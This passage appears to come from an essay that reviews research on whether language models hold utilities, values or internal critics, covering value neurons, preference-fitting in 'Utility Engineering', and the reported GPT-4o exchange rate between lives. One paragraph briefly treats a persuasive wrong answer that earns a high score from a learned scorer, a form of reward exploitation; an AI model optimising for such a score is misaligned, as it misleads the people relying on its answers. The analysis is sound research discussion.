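| Units that a probe for predicting the next token relied on | 76.4% |
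| Units that a standard importance measure picked out | 65.8% |

In a related test on one layer, removing the value neurons lowered accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks by 16 to 40 percentage points. Accuracy rose by 3.6 points on one test of factual recall and fell by 3.0 points on another.

These results show that the model contains information about its likely success and that the units carrying it matter for reasoning, but not that the model uses a forecast to choose its next step. Accuracy fell to 1.2% when the researchers disabled the value neurons in one layer, which looks more like general damage than the loss of an estimate of progress. Damage also has more chances to cause a mistake in a long solution than in a short factual answer. Xu and colleagues call their causal evidence preliminary and note that value neurons may overlap with units that are unusually active for other reasons.

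Even if the model does use the value neurons, they would be a critic and not a utility function, because Xu and colleagues define value as the chance that this particular model will go on to answer correctly.

### Utilities inferred from a model's choices

A different approach is to ignore the model's internal activity and ask what its choices reveal, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did for people. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer, and repeated this for many pairs. They then gave each outcome an average utility and a variance, which they adjusted to fit the model's choices. If the average for x is higher than the average for y by D, and the two variances add up to S, the chance that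 the model picks x is

$$P = \Phi\bigl(D / \sqrt{S}\bigr).$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick x 84% of the time. The formula fitted larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

In the most relevant experiment, Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models value some states for what they lead to. They wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states, two final states and the probabilities of getting from each starting state to each final state. Suppose hard work leads to a promotion 70% of the time and coasting 20%. If a model's utilities are 2 for a promotion and −1 for no promotion, the value of hard work is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1, and the value of coasting is 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4. The researchers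 measured how closely a model's utilities for all four states matched a value function with rewards only at the end.

The match was closer for larger models. It was much worse when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely. This control shows that the method does not fit just any set of numbers.

A model that passes this test has given hard work a utility of 1.1 that depends on what hard work is likely to achieve, so in the terms used here that number is a value. Many of the other 500 outcomes are also gambles when described more fully. Half a million dollars, for example, is worth having mainly for what it might buy. Mazeika and colleagues found that a model's utility for a party winning an election was close to the average of its utilities for that party's possible candidates, which fits Jeffrey's averaging rule. Their "utility function"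 is therefore closer to a list of desirabilities, some of which would change if the model learned new facts.

The test result also has a simpler explanation. People speak well of promotions and of hard work, and a model could have learned both attitudes from text without connecting them. A more direct test would be to tell a model that promotions at a certain firm now depend on a lottery. If the model connects the two, the utility of hard work there should fall, while the utility of a promotion should stay the same.

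Critics of this kind of research doubt that short survey questions measure stable values. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell reported in 2025 that language models' answers to surveys of cultural values varied considerably with the format of the questions. Mazeika and colleagues checked for this by changing the language, wording and labels of their questions for two OpenAI models, and found that the utilities remained highly correlated.

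A high correlation gives less support to the most widely discussed result in "Utility Engineering", that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The paper derives such rates by fitting utility to the logarithm of the number of lives, $U(N) = a \ln N + b$. If two countries have the same $a$, the exchange rate is $e^{(b_1 - b_2)/a}$, so a gap of only $2.3a$ between $b_1$ and $b_2$ gives a rate of ten. When $a$ is small, a slight change in the measured utilities can therefore change the rate greatly. GPT-4o may also deny any such preference when asked directly, and the same policy produces both answers.

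Forced choices are also a problem because a model with no preference still has to answer. When two options were close, GPT-4o tended to pick the one labelled A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the one labelled B. Mazeika and colleagues treat this as indifference and average over both orders, which improves the fit. But a model with no view about how the two outcomes compare would make the same choices, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires an agent that can compare any two outcomes.

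It is also unclear how far these utilities guide behaviour. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility somewhat more than 60% of the time. This is well above chance if there are many options, but it leaves many choices unexplained.

### The three tests without a reward or a critic

The reward for a right answer passes the learning test and the error test, as the reward in CoinRun did. It can also pass the computation test on tasks like those in training, where longer reasoning leads to more right answers even without a reward. Passing these tests does not show that the model pursues the reward. On unfamiliar tasks, the extra reasoning could serve something else that training happened to reward.

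With a learned scorer, neither the score nor true correctness passes both tests. The score passes the computation test, because drawing more answers always moves the choice towards a higher score. It fails the error test, because if the score were the objective, the persuasive wrong answer that scored 0.95 would be the best answer and not a mistake. True correctness passes the error test but fails the computation test, because past a certain number of samples the choices move away from it, as MuZero's did in the pit example.

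Unlike in AlphaZero, the policy here produces the thinking as well as the answer. If the objective were to give the answer that the model would give at once, thinking could only lead away from it, so the policy fails the computation test. If the objective were instead to follow the policy through all its reasoning, whatever answer came out would be correct by definition, so the policy fails the error test.

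Utilities inferred from choices are the most promising candidate inside the model itself. The utilities of final outcomes could pass the learning test, and they would provide a standard for judging whether the values of earlier states are right or wrong. We don't know whether these utilities pass the computation test, because Mazeika and colleagues asked for a one-letter reply, which left their models no room to reason first. An experiment could measure a model's utilities in this way, let it think for longer and longer about practical decisions, and record whether it chose the outcomes with the highest utility more often. If its stated utilities also changed with longer thought, the researchers would have to explain which set the thinking was supposed to serve.
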